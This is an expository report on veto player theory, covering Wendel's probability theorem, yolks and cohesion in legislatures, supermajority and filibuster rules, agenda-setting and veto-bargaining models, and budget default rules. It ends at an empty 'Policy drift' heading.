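By the half-space condition, some change is possible exactly when all the ideal points are on one side of a line or plane through the status quo. In the early 1960s the mathematician J. G. Wendel found the probability of this for random points. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, restate his theorem and give a new proof. ("Absorption" in their title means that the random points surround the origin, which here is the status quo, so it corresponds to deadlock and has nothing to do with Tsebelis's absorption rule.)

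The theorem has two conditions. The first is symmetry. If any of the players moved to the exact opposite side of the status quo, the new arrangement would have to be as likely as the old one. The second condition rules out certain coincidences. With two issues, for example, no two players may be on the same straight line through the status quo. The players' distances from the status quo do not matter, and their positions need not be independent. If there are n players and d issues, the chance that some change is possible is

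2^−(n−1) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1.

Suppose there are ten veto players, each at a fixed distance from the status quo but equally likely to be on either side of it. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely arrangements. With one issue, change is possible in only two of them, when all the players are on the left or all are on the right. The probability that change is possible is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

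With two issues, a reform can go in any direction on the plane. In a given arrangement, each player supports a small step in half of the directions and opposes it in the other half. As the direction of reform turns through a full circle, each player therefore switches twice. The ten players switch 20 times in total, which gives 20 combinations of supporters and opponents. For each combination, moving all the opponents to the opposite side of the status quo produces an arrangement in which everyone supports the reform. Change is therefore possible in 20 of the 1,024 arrangements, or about 2 per cent. The same method gives 92 arrangements for three issues and 512, exactly half of the total, for five.

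The table shows the chance that some change is possible. These are illustrative calculations from Wendel's formula, not estimates for real legislatures.

| Veto players | One issue | Two issues | Three issues | Five issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

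More issues help the players agree on a change because they can move policy in more directions, and only one direction has to suit everyone. The package of two budget increases, for example, suited both A and B.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) expresses the formula in terms of coin tosses. The chance of change equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Each extra veto player adds a toss, and each extra issue allows one more head. The chance is exactly one half when there are twice as many players as issues, a threshold that *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) also derives from Wendel's result. So if the chance is even, adding two players and one issue leaves it even. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that probable change gives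 way to probable deadlock within a band of ratios around two players per issue, and that this band narrows as the number of issues grows.

Parties may effectively be bargaining over fewer issues than are on the agenda. If ten parties' positions on five issues all follow from their place on a left-right scale, and the status quo is on the same scale, the parties' ideal points lie on a single line through the status quo. This violates the second condition of the theorem. The parties are in effect bargaining over one issue, so the chance of change is 0.002 instead of 0.5.

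The players also have to be able to combine the issues in one package. Suppose a rule forces ten players to vote on each of five issues separately, and their positions on one issue are unrelated to their positions on the others. The chance that they can change at least one of the five policies is about 0.01, compared with 0.5 if they could vote on a package. The formula gives only the chance that some change is possible, and that change may be very small.

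The assumption of symmetry matters just as much, because it puts the status quo in the middle of the players. For ten players and one issue, Wendel's formula gives a chance of change of 0.002. The earlier calculation, which placed the status quo at random on a line, gave 0.18, about ninety times as high. Many veto players are thus a much greater obstacle to changing a policy near the centre of their positions than to changing one that has become extreme.

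## Cohesion inside collective bodies and supermajority rules

So far this report has treated each veto player as having a single ideal point. That suits a president, but the House of Representatives has 435 members who want different things. What the House accepts depends on how far apart their preferences are and how many votes a bill needs.

On a single issue, a chamber that decides by simple majority behaves like one person, because it accepts exactly what its median member accepts. Suppose an odd number of members line up according to the defence budget they want. If the median member, who stands in the middle, prefers a proposal to the status quo, so does everyone on one side of her, and together they are a majority. If she prefers the status quo, so does everyone on her other side, and together they can defeat the proposal.

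With two or more issues there is usually no such member. Suppose a committee of three sets the budgets for defence and social security by majority vote, and the status quo is (0,0), again in tens of billions. Member 1, at (−1,−1), wants to cut both budgets. Member 2, at (3,−1), wants much more for defence and less for social security, and member 3, at (−1,2), wants less for defence and more for social security. If each had a veto, nothing could change, because their ideal points surround the status quo. Under majority rule, any two can outvote the third. Members 2 and 3 both gain from (0.6, 0.8), which adds 6 billion to defence and 8 billion to social security. Members 1 and 2 could agree to cut social security by 10 billion, and members 1 and 3 to cut defence by 10 billion. Whatever the committee adopts, some pair will prefer another policy, so the committee's core is empty.

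### The yolk

A majority can still move policy only so far in one step. Tsebelis takes this limit from earlier work on voting by John Ferejohn, Richard McKelvey and Edward Packel. On a plane, a line is a median line if each side, counting the line itself, contains a majority of the members. The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line or, with more issues, the smallest ball that meets every median plane. For three members, it is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle. In the committee, the yolk is centred on the status quo and has a radius of 1.

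Let C be the centre of the yolk, r its radius and d the distance from C to the status quo. Every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of C.

To see why, let y be such a policy, t its distance from the status quo q, and v the direction from q to y. Everyone who prefers y has an ideal point more than t/2 ahead of q in that direction. These members are a majority, so there is a median line at right angles to v that is also more than t/2 ahead. The yolk meets this line, so C is more than t/2 − r ahead. The distance formula used for the half-space condition then gives

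|y − C|² = d² − 2t v·(C − q) + t² < d² + 2rt

Since t is at most d + |y − C|, it follows that

|y − C|² − d² < 2r(d + |y − C|)

and dividing both sides by d + |y − C| leaves |y − C| < d + 2r.

In the committee, d is 0 and r is 1, so a majority can move policy by less than 2 units, or 20 billion. Each of the three pairs can move it by an amount arbitrarily close to this limit.

Tsebelis uses the bound to replace a whole chamber with one fictitious player at C. An individual at C would accept policies within d of her ideal point, while the chamber's circle has a radius of d + 2r. This 2r margin is usually small in a large chamber. Tsebelis cites calculations by D. H. Koehler in which the yolk shrinks, on average, as the number of voters with distinct positions grows. The margin can still matter when the status quo lies between the president, the House and the Senate. Three individuals in those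 positions would be deadlocked, but two chambers and a president may be able to make small changes.

A majority winset lies inside the circle, but it has an irregular shape and can be much smaller. Two chambers may therefore have overlapping circles and still not agree on any change to the status quo.

### Fixed coalitions and shifting majorities

Tsebelis's example of a parliament with five equal parties has ten possible three-party majorities. If alliances shift from bill to bill, any of these majorities can pass a policy, whereas under a fixed three-party coalition only that coalition can.

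The difference is easy to measure if the five parties stand at equal distances around a circle with the status quo at its centre. Five of the ten possible three-party coalitions consist of neighbours, who can agree on a change because they are all on one side of some line through the centre. The other five, such as parties 1, 2 and 4, surround the status quo and cannot agree on any change. The winsets of the five neighbouring coalitions are equal in size and do not overlap, so a fixed coalition of neighbours permits a fifth of the changes that shifting majorities permit.

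In Tsebelis's account, the European Union moved the opposite way, from many individual veto players to one collective player. Until the Single European Act of 1987, governments in the Council of Ministers decided by unanimity in practice. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, and within five years the member states had adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The new rule was probably only part of the cause, since governments presumably accepted it because they wanted a single market.

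Coalitions with more parties than they need for a majority are harder to classify. Five parties governed Italy in the 1980s, although the Christian Democrats and the Socialists had a majority between them. Tsebelis counts all five as veto players, because a small partner who loses an important vote can resign and force the others to form a new government. But he concedes that a party may dislike a bill without wanting a crisis over it, in which case it has no veto on that bill.

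### Why cohesion works in opposite directions

In the third proposition of his founding article, Tsebelis argues that cohesion, the similarity of aims within a collective veto player, makes policy more stable because it shrinks the body's yolk. Under simple majority rule, disagreement within the body helps reformers because it gives them several possible majorities to try. If every member of the committee of three moved halfway towards the status quo, the radius of the yolk would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the limit on a change from 20 billion to 10 billion.

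This effect occurs only with at least two issues. On a single issue, the yolk of a chamber with an odd number of members is one point, the median, however far apart the other members are. The table compares two five-member chambers with a defence budget of 20 billion. They have the same median, but the second is much less cohesive.

| Members' ideal points (billions) | Budgets that can pass with three votes | Budgets that can pass with four votes |
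|---|---|---|
| 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 50 |
| 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 30 |

Under simple majority rule, cohesion makes no difference here, because the member at 40 decides in both chambers. If a bill needs four votes, the second-lowest member must also support any increase. She wants 35 billion and accepts anything up to 50 in the cohesive chamber, but wants 25 billion and accepts nothing above 30 in the divided one. Disagreement becomes an obstacle under a supermajority rule because reformers can leave out fewer of the members who disagree with them.

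More generally, if the n voting members of a chamber are numbered from the lowest ideal point to the highest and a bill needs m votes, the policies between member n − m + 1 and member m are stuck. When a bill needs four votes out of five, these are the second and fourth members, so budgets between 35 and 45 billion are stuck in the cohesive chamber and budgets between 25 and 55 billion in the divided one. Under unanimity, all policies between the first member and the last are stuck, and this range is the core of a group of individual veto players.

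Tsebelis uses "q-cohesion" to mean how close the member whose vote completes a supermajority is to the centre of the body. This differs from the size of the yolk, which is zero in both of these chambers. When he says that cohesion increases stability under simple majority rule and reduces it under supermajority rule, he is therefore using one word for two measurements.

With several issues, a supermajority rule can also restore the safe policies that simple majority rule eliminates. If there are k issues and a bill needs more than k/(k + 1) of the votes, a geometric result called the centrepoint theorem guarantees that the core contains at least one policy. For two issues, this threshold is two-thirds. Below the threshold, a core may still exist, but only for some arrangements of the members' positions.

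Cohesion also differs from party discipline. Cohesion is the extent to which a party's members agree before they discuss a bill, and discipline is the leaders' ability to make them vote together afterwards. Discipline affects how coalitions bargain. If each party first settles on a common position, it negotiates as a single point with no yolk. If the leaders strike a deal and then submit it to their parties, a wider range of deals is possible. Tsebelis expects leaders who are close to their coalition partners to prefer the second procedure, and leaders with more extreme views to commit themselves in advance through a party vote. Without discipline, a deal may fail in parliament, as in Italy, where deputies used secret ballots to defeat their own governments until open voting began in 1988.

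Tsebelis treats party cohesion as given because he cannot say which influences on it matter most. Plurality elections may encourage broad parties with little internal agreement, and party lists give leaders control over nominations, which increases discipline.

### Hidden supermajorities

Some bodies need a supermajority in practice although their rules mention only a majority. An absolute-majority rule, for example, demands yes votes from more than half of all members, including those who stay away. If a share a of the members are absent or abstain, the yes votes must exceed

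(1/2)/(1 − a)

as a share of those voting. When 25 per cent are absent, a bill needs more than two-thirds of the votes, and when a third are absent it needs more than three-quarters. Tsebelis says that a bill needs unanimity when half are absent, but strictly even unanimity would then fall one vote short.

Under some procedures, the European Parliament needed an absolute majority of all its members to propose amendments, so absences could defeat an amendment that most of those voting supported. Members divided their time between Strasbourg, Brussels and their constituencies, and some were also mayors. Tsebelis reports that the Parliament's leaders therefore made reducing absenteeism a priority and held most votes on Wednesdays.

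A party that always votes no has the same effect, and the formula still works if a is that party's share of the seats. During the Cold War, governments of the French Fourth Republic often announced that they would not count Communist votes in their favour. If the votes of a party with a quarter of the seats cannot count towards a majority, a government needs two-thirds of the remaining votes to reach half of the whole chamber.

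Tsebelis adds a sixth party of this kind, which refuses every bill, to his five-party parliament. A majority is now four votes out of six, so reformers need four of the other five parties. If those five are positioned around the circle as before, any four of them surround the status quo, and no change is possible. The new party has no veto of its own, but its refusal blocks every change the five could have made without it.

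### The filibuster and divided government

In the United States Senate, a bill needs only a simple majority in the final vote, but opponents can prevent that vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that ending debate takes 60 votes on most legislation, while nominations and budget measures need a simple majority. Tsebelis puts the minority that can block a bill at 40 senators, but in a full Senate it takes 41, because 40 opponents leave the 60 supporters needed to end debate.

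According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress* (2016), the Senate changed the cloture threshold in 1975 from two-thirds of senators present and voting to three-fifths of all senators in office. The old rule required 67 votes in a full chamber, but only 59 if twelve senators were absent. The present requirement does not fall when senators are absent, so absences always help a bill's opponents. With ten senators absent, the 60 votes needed are two-thirds of those who remain.

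If the hundred senators line up from left to right, policies between the 41st and the 60th are stuck. The Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. If every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, the 41st senator will be a Democrat and the 60th a Republican, so the stuck range will include the whole gap between the parties. Under simple majority rule, only policies between the 50th and 51st senators, both Democrats, would be stuck.

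The minority's power depends on the majority's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975*, ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules formally takes two-thirds of those voting, but Greene notes that a simple majority can effectively override the rules. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has urged Senate Republicans to do this to pass a voter identification bill. Democrats are now divided over the same step.

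Ending the filibuster might achieve little for the Democrats before 2029, because Trump could still veto their bills, as Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out. When every senator votes, the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto is more than enough to end a filibuster, so the filibuster adds no obstacle to a bill the president will veto.

Tsebelis relied on the filibuster to explain an apparent failure of his theory. When different parties control the presidency and Congress, the veto players are usually further apart, so fewer important laws should pass. Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (2005, first published in 1991) rejects the belief that American government works well only under one-party control. According to TIME's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?*, his averages for 1947 to 1990 were 13 major laws under one-party control and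 12 under divided control.

Tsebelis replies that one-party control rarely gives the governing party 60 senators. Important bills therefore need support from both parties whether or not one party controls the government, and a president of either party is unlikely to veto them. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel reaches a similar conclusion. In his theory, the decisive legislator is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, so deadlock is normal even under one-party control, and successful bills usually have bipartisan support. The Affordable Care Act is an exception that fits this account. The Senate passed it without Republican votes in 2009, when Democrats and their independent allies briefly held exactly 60 seats.

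The reply is weaker for the earlier part of Mayhew's period. The Congressional Research Service links the reform campaigns of 1953 to 1975 to the blocking of certain legislation, such as civil rights bills, and says filibusters have become more common in recent Congresses. If most major bills in the 1950s faced no filibuster, the need to overcome one cannot explain why divided government made so little difference then.

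Later research also casts doubt on the finding. Tsebelis mentions Sarah Binder's data, in which divided government reduces the share of potential laws that pass. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* sorts all 17,663 public laws of that period into four levels of importance. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 per cent, had no substantive effect on laws one level below, and increased the number of trivial ones. Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer (2018), in *Divided Government and Significant Legislation*, went back to 1789 and found that one-party control added one significant act per two-year Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth.

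These results support Tsebelis's original prediction better than they support his reply. If the filibuster had made every significant law bipartisan, one-party control should have added almost nothing. The filibuster may still explain why the effect of one-party control is modest. Other influences are clearly larger, since Ansolabehere and colleagues found that party control cannot explain the broad historical trends. For example, Richard Nixon, facing a Democratic Congress in 1969, was far more successful than William McKinley was with a Republican one in 1897.

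## The power to propose

If one actor writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it, that actor can pick its favorite change from the winset. Political scientists call this actor the agenda setter.

The standard model of agenda setting comes from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. The agenda setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other side rejects it, the status quo stays in force. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) applies the model to officials who ask voters to approve a budget.

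Suppose the status quo is 0, player A's ideal point is 3 and player B's is 1. A accepts anything up to 6 and B anything up to 2, so the winset runs from 0 to 2. If A makes the offer, it proposes 2, the policy closest to its ideal point that B will accept, which leaves B no better off than under the status quo. If B makes the offer, it proposes and gets its own ideal point, 1.

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the general solution. If the proposer's ideal point c and the responder's ideal point p are both above the status quo q, the proposal is

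min(c, 2p − q)

If B's ideal point were 1.5 or higher, A could propose 3 and B would accept it. A would also get 3 if the status quo were −1, because B would accept a larger change from a worse status quo. If B's ideal point were below the status quo, A could not improve on the status quo, so A would have no reason to propose anything.

In this model B never uses its veto, because A knows what B will accept and never asks for more. Yet the veto moves the outcome from 3 to 2. Cameron and McCarty conclude that rare vetoes are not evidence of a weak veto. They also report David Primo's result that B can't get a better offer by rejecting 2, even if A can propose again after each rejection. In the last round A has no reason to offer anything but 2, so B gains nothing by waiting for it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

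The proposer has the same advantage when there are several issues. In the earlier example with two budgets, A wanted 20 billion more for defence and B wanted 20 billion more for social security. If A writes the package, it proposes about 14 billion more for defence and 6 billion more for social security. If B writes it, it proposes the reverse.

The power to propose matters less as the winset shrinks, because every successful proposal has to come from inside it. Suppose a third veto player with an ideal point of 0.25 joins A and B on the line. The winset now runs only from 0 to 0.5. It no longer matters whether A or B writes the bill, because both would propose 0.5, but the new player would propose 0.25.

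More generally, suppose that all the veto players are on the same side of the status quo and the nearest is a distance m away. Every proposal then lies between m and 2m from the status quo, so changing the proposer can move the outcome by at most m. In the earlier calculation, with randomly placed players and a status quo at the end of the line, m averages 0.33 for two veto players and 0.09 for ten. Control of the agenda therefore matters most in systems with few veto players.

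### Governments, Congress and referendums

Tsebelis points out that the usual names for political systems mislead people about who sets the agenda. In a parliamentary system, the government writes most important bills. Parliament can amend them in theory, but the government has procedural advantages that keep the final law close to its proposal. One of these is the confidence vote, which forces parliament to either accept a bill as it stands or bring down the government. In 1995, members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to a budget. The prime minister called a confidence vote, and the budget passed without them.

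In the United States, Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. Presidents can draw attention to an issue, but they do not control the text. When Bill Clinton's health care plan reached Congress, the committees considered so many contradictory changes that no usable draft remained. Tsebelis also sees presidents' repeated requests for an item veto as a sign of weakness.

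The override rule weakens the president further. Suppose that the status quo is 0, Congress's ideal point is 3 and the president's is 0.5. Without an override, Congress could move policy no further than 1, because the president would veto anything higher. But if the legislator whose vote completes a two-thirds majority has an ideal point of 1, she will accept anything up to 2. Congress can therefore pass 2, although the president prefers the status quo.

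A veto is also better at limiting spending than at raising it. If a failed budget would leave spending below what both sides want, a president who wants less than Congress does can use the veto to force a compromise. A president who wants more has to accept Congress's figure, since a veto would leave him with even less. Cameron and McCarty cite a statistical study of federal spending by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins that supports this prediction.

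Under the European Union's cooperation procedure of 1987, the European Parliament made the last offer to the Council of Ministers. The Maastricht Treaty added a codecision procedure in which the Council made the last offer to the Parliament. Tsebelis infers that the Parliament set the agenda under the first procedure and the Council under the second. He admits that this account is very simplified, and other scholars have disputed it.

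Whoever writes the question in a referendum has the power to propose. Suppose the status quo is 0, the median voter is at 1, the president is at 3 and the legislature is at −1. The legislature would veto any increase. But if the president can put a question directly to the voters, he can propose 2 and win. The referendum replaces the existing veto players with the electorate, and the threat of one may make the legislature give way. But the president has to judge the voters correctly, and Charles de Gaulle misjudged them in 1969, when they rejected his proposal.

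Where citizens can start a referendum themselves, groups compete to write the question. Tsebelis expects the rules for collecting signatures to influence who wins. If groups can pay people to collect signatures, he expects rich groups with extreme aims to have an advantage. If current policy is at 0 and the median voter is at 1, a group on the right could move policy to almost 2, and a group on the left could later move it most of the way back. If only volunteers can collect signatures, he expects questions that many people care about to have an advantage. These expectations are conjecture, since he says he does not know the rules that different countries and states use.

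Voters may also struggle to tell what a measure would do. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know the status quo better than the alternative and are unsure what the agenda setter wants. These voters can look for clues, such as endorsements they trust. Lupia used the model to identify when ballot measures serve the majority and when they serve organised minorities that control the agenda.

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that his and Romer's model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes a single agenda setter who makes one offer, has ready-made proposals to choose from and faces a responder who understands them. The results can change substantially when any of these assumptions fails.

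### Repeated proposals where nobody has a veto

Primo found that further offers make no difference when the responder has a veto. In a majority-rule body, an agenda setter can gain much more from repeated proposals, because almost every policy may lose a majority vote to some other policy.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a chair who makes a proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. A majority chooses between the proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the policy left after the last round takes effect. In every round, the voters work out where each choice will lead.

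In their example there are four policies, which the chair ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst. Three voters rank them as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, and there are three rounds. The chair proposes y, then x, then w, and all three proposals pass. In the first round, the voters can foresee that accepting y will lead to w. If they reject y, the chair will have two rounds left, which is enough to reach x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y.

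The chair gets her favourite policy, although all three voters prefer the original default, z. They would do better to reject every proposal, but they cannot rely on each other to do so, because if z were still the default in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would abandon it for y. Giving voter 1 a veto would prevent this. She likes z best, so she would block every proposal and z would remain.

The result holds only if the chair controls all the proposals, can adapt them after each vote, and has enough rounds before a fixed deadline. Earlier studies of bargaining without a deadline found that the possibility of endless reconsideration severely limits the chair. The result also requires that no voter has an individual veto and that, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer.

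This last condition almost always holds if there are at least three issues, or if the chair can offer voters money or local projects. With such transfers and simple majority rule, three rounds are enough. The condition usually fails when there are only one or two issues. On a single issue with the default at 0, the median voter at 1 and the chair at 3, the chair gets 2 however many rounds there are, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. When the range of policies is continuous, the result guarantees only that the chair can come very close to her favourite policy.

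By Tsebelis's measure, policy is less stable in a parliament with shifting majorities than in one with a fixed coalition. If one person controls the agenda until a deadline, she may benefit most from this flexibility.

### When good proposals take work

Most models of agenda setting treat the possible policies as given. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, assume instead that somebody has to develop them. In their model, a policy has a position on a left-right line and a level of quality, which covers things all sides value, such as lower costs or better administration. Each player's benefit from a policy is its quality minus the squared distance between its position and the player's ideal point. Two developers, one on each side, can put resources into creating a better policy. A decision-maker in the centre chooses a proposal, and two veto players can block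 it.

Suppose the developers are at −1 and 1, the veto players at −0.5 and 0.5, and the decision-maker at 0. Producing a unit of quality reduces a developer's benefit by three units. The status quo is at −0.5 and has zero quality. If policies differed only in position, no change would be possible, because the left veto player already has its ideal policy.

The developer on the right dislikes the status quo enough to put effort into an alternative. By Hirsch and Shotts's formulas, it develops a policy at 0 with a quality of 0.25. This is just enough to compensate the left veto player for a move of 0.5, since 0.5² is 0.25. For the left developer, producing enough quality to beat this proposal would take more effort than winning is worth. The decision-maker gets a benefit of 0.25. Without veto players, both developers would compete for his approval, and he could expect only about 0.14.

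The veto players help the decision-maker here because they are somewhat extreme and the status quo is far from the centre. If the status quo were at 0, neither developer would find it worthwhile to act, and the decision-maker would lose the benefits of competition.

Moderate veto players also reduce development. They limit both how far a developer can move policy and how much it can lose if its opponent wins, so both developers have less reason to invest. Very extreme veto players demand so much quality that even the developer that most dislikes the status quo may give up. In this example, with a status quo of −0.2, all development stops once the veto players are 0.8 or more from the centre.

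Hirsch and Shotts use the model to explain changes in the United States Senate. Since the 1970s, the senators whose votes decide whether a filibuster succeeds have moved apart faster than the middle members of the two parties. Over the same period, the Senate shifted from both parties developing bills to the majority developing most of them, and then to frequent deadlock. The model predicts this sequence, but Hirsch and Shotts note that Congress has also cut its own capacity to develop policy, so it is impossible to tell from this history how much of the change is due to the veto players.

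### Why agreements fail

If everyone knows what everyone else will accept, a proposer should find a policy in the winset whenever one exists. Real negotiations often fail anyway, partly because the proposer has to guess what the others will accept.

Suppose that A, at 3, does not know whether B's ideal point is 1 or 2. B will accept a proposal of 2 in either case, but will accept a proposal of 3, A's ideal point, only if B is at 2. A proposal of 2 would leave policy one unit from A's ideal point, while a veto would leave it at the status quo of 0, three units away. A therefore proposes 3 if it thinks the chance that B is at 1 is less than one in three. If B is at 1, it vetoes the bill, although both would have preferred any policy between 0 and 2 to the status quo. Cameron and McCarty use this kind of model to explain why vetoes happen at all, and it predicts more of them when the two sides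 are further apart.

Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, work out a case in which the proposer does not know the vetoer's ideal point. The status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal point is 1, and the proposer's losses grow with the square of the distance from that point. If the vetoer's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the proposer's best offer is 2/3. The vetoer rejects it whenever the vetoer's ideal point is below 1/3, which happens two-thirds of the time. In half of all cases, the vetoer wants to move the other way, so no agreement is possible. In another sixth, the vetoer would have accepted a smaller change.

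They also consider a vetoer who does not know her own ideal point, perhaps because she has not studied the issue. The proposer can then commission a study and choose what it will reveal. In this example, the best study for the proposer reveals only whether her ideal point is above −1/3. If it is, her expected ideal point is 1/3, and she is just willing to accept 2/3. The same proposal now passes two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. But the vetoer would have rejected every additional agreement if she had known her ideal point, so each one leaves her worse off than the status quo.

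A second offer gives the vetoer a reason to bluff. If B is at 2 and A proposes 3, B prefers the proposal to the status quo. But if B vetoes it and A concludes that B must be at 1, A will next propose 2, B's ideal point. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner 2023) shows that such bluffing need not destroy the proposer's advantage.

Suppose that the proposer is at 1 and the vetoer is at either 0.4 or 0.6. The proposer first offers slightly less than 0.2. A vetoer at 0.4 accepts, but one at 0.6 refuses because she would rather wait for the next offer, which is 1. The proposer then knows that she prefers 1 to the status quo, so he can insist on it. This strategy works if both sides are patient, and it benefits the proposer if the vetoer is probably at 0.6. The same model often has other equilibria in which the proposer quickly concedes, so the outcome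 may depend on what each side expects of the other.

Guessing wrong does not explain every veto. Congress may want the president to veto a popular bill because doing so makes him look extreme to voters. Cameron and McCarty cite a study by John Gilmour, who found that newspapers had predicted most of the vetoes he examined. If journalists could see a veto coming, Congress probably could too. Another study found that presidents lose public approval after vetoes, which would give an opposing Congress a motive to provoke them.

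Agreement can also fail because the responder cannot evaluate the proposal. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) consider a proposer who privately knows which policies are feasible and selects one. He does not know whether the responder has the expertise to judge it. If she does not, she has to ask why he chose this policy over the other feasible ones.

Their main example has eight feasible policies. Each gives the proposer a random benefit x, which averages 1, and gives the responder 2 − x. A policy picked at random would benefit both sides about 86 per cent of the time. But the proposer's favourite of the eight gives him 2.7 on average, which leaves the responder with an average loss of 0.7.

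Suppose the responder has a one-in-four chance of understanding a proposal. If she always approved proposals she did not understand, the proposer would too often pick the policy that was best for him alone. If she always rejected them, he would propose only policies that benefit both, and she would be wrong to reject those. In equilibrium, she approves about 17 per cent of the proposals she does not understand. The proposer offers a policy that benefits both in 84 per cent of cases, but only 34 per cent of his proposals pass.

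The proposer would gain by letting a lottery select the policy, because the responder would then always accept. The proposer's average benefit would rise from 0.58 to 0.90. Both sides would also gain if the responder were somewhat more likely to understand the proposal. Ali and his co-authors suggest that Woodrow Wilson might have met less suspicion in 1919 if he had involved the Senate in drafting the Treaty of Versailles, which it rejected. The example illustrates the mechanism but does not test it, since many senators also objected to the treaty's contents.

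The model complicates Tsebelis's use of the winset to measure policy stability. When more policies are feasible, both sides are more likely to prefer at least one of them to the status quo, but the proposer also has more chances to choose one that harms the responder. In this example, the approval rate falls towards 25 per cent as the number of policies grows, even though almost every proposal is then good for both sides.

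Negotiators can also block an agreement by committing themselves in advance. A government may announce at home that it will accept nothing less than a certain share, which makes it harder to back down. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, model this tactic with players who divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every player can announce a minimum demand. Each announcement has some chance of becoming binding for that round; otherwise, the player finds an excuse to drop it. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division. Everyone knows everyone else's position, and everyone loses from delay.

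Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which every player demands so much that a deal fails if two or more demands become binding. Each player is betting that the others will have to back down. A player who asked for less could make a deal more likely, but only by giving up everything she hoped to gain from the tactic. If each demand has an even chance of becoming binding, three players reach a deal in half of all rounds, and ten players in about 1 per cent.

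Three players can also reach an equilibrium with modest demands and no delay, but only if announcements become binding at least 63 per cent of the time. If they bind less often, each player is tempted to raise her demand and gain when someone else has to back down. This threshold rises with the number of players.

The delay disappears if the rule requires the consent of all players but one. The proposer can then leave out whoever demands the most, so the players undercut each other until nobody makes an aggressive demand. Buchanan and Tullock expected the time and effort needed to reach a decision to rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, delay appears only at the last step, when every player gains a veto. But the veto protects its holders from being left out. With three players and majority rule, the proposer keeps more than two-thirds of the sum,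 one partner gets less than a third, and the other player gets nothing.

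## What stays in force when agreement fails

In the examples so far, a failed proposal left everything as it was, which obscures the difference between three things that people call the status quo: the text of a law, the results it produces, and the reversion point, or what takes effect if the players reach no agreement. Tsebelis describes every new policy outcome as a departure from an earlier one. This works best when the three coincide, but they often differ. If a law fixes a pension at 500 euros a month and prices double, the text stays the same but the pension buys half as much. If the law also expires in December, the reversion point is whatever applied before it, even while the pension is still being paid.

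### Budgets that continue and budgets that lapse

Suppose last year's defence budget was 40 billion, the legislature wants 50 billion, and a new president wants 10 billion. If last year's budget continues by default, the two are deadlocked and spending stays at 40 billion.

If the budget lapses to zero instead, both sides want more than the default. The president accepts anything up to 20 billion, so the legislature can propose 20 billion and get it. Spending falls by half, although the players have the same aims and vetoes as before.

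A third possibility is that the 40 billion was a temporary increase from 25 billion and expires this year. Spending then returns to 25 billion, and the president can block any extension.

| Default rule | Budget without agreement (billions) | Budget if the legislature proposes | Budget if the president proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's budget continues | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The budget lapses | 0 | 20 | 10 |
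| A temporary increase expires | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The president gains from a lapse because her preferred budget is closer to zero than the legislature's, so she has less to lose if talks fail. But a lapse does not always favour the side that wants to spend less. If the president wanted 30 billion, as in the earlier example, she would accept up to 60 billion rather than have no defence budget, and the legislature could get the full 50 billion it wants.

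An expiry date changes whose veto matters. Any veto player who supports a temporary law can block its repeal until it expires, but after that any veto player who opposes it can block its re-enactment. A scheduled start date has a similar effect, because anyone who wants to stop the change must win over the other veto players before that date.

All these defaults exist in practice. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, note that more than half of the United States federal budget is mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare, which continues until someone changes the law. Discretionary spending, about a third of the budget, is zero by default. Britain's income tax lapses every year unless Parliament renews it. The American tax cuts of 2001 were set to expire after ten years, and many provisions of that year's Patriot Act after four.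 Some defaults follow a formula. Many countries link benefits to inflation, so payments change each year without a change in the law.

### Policy drift

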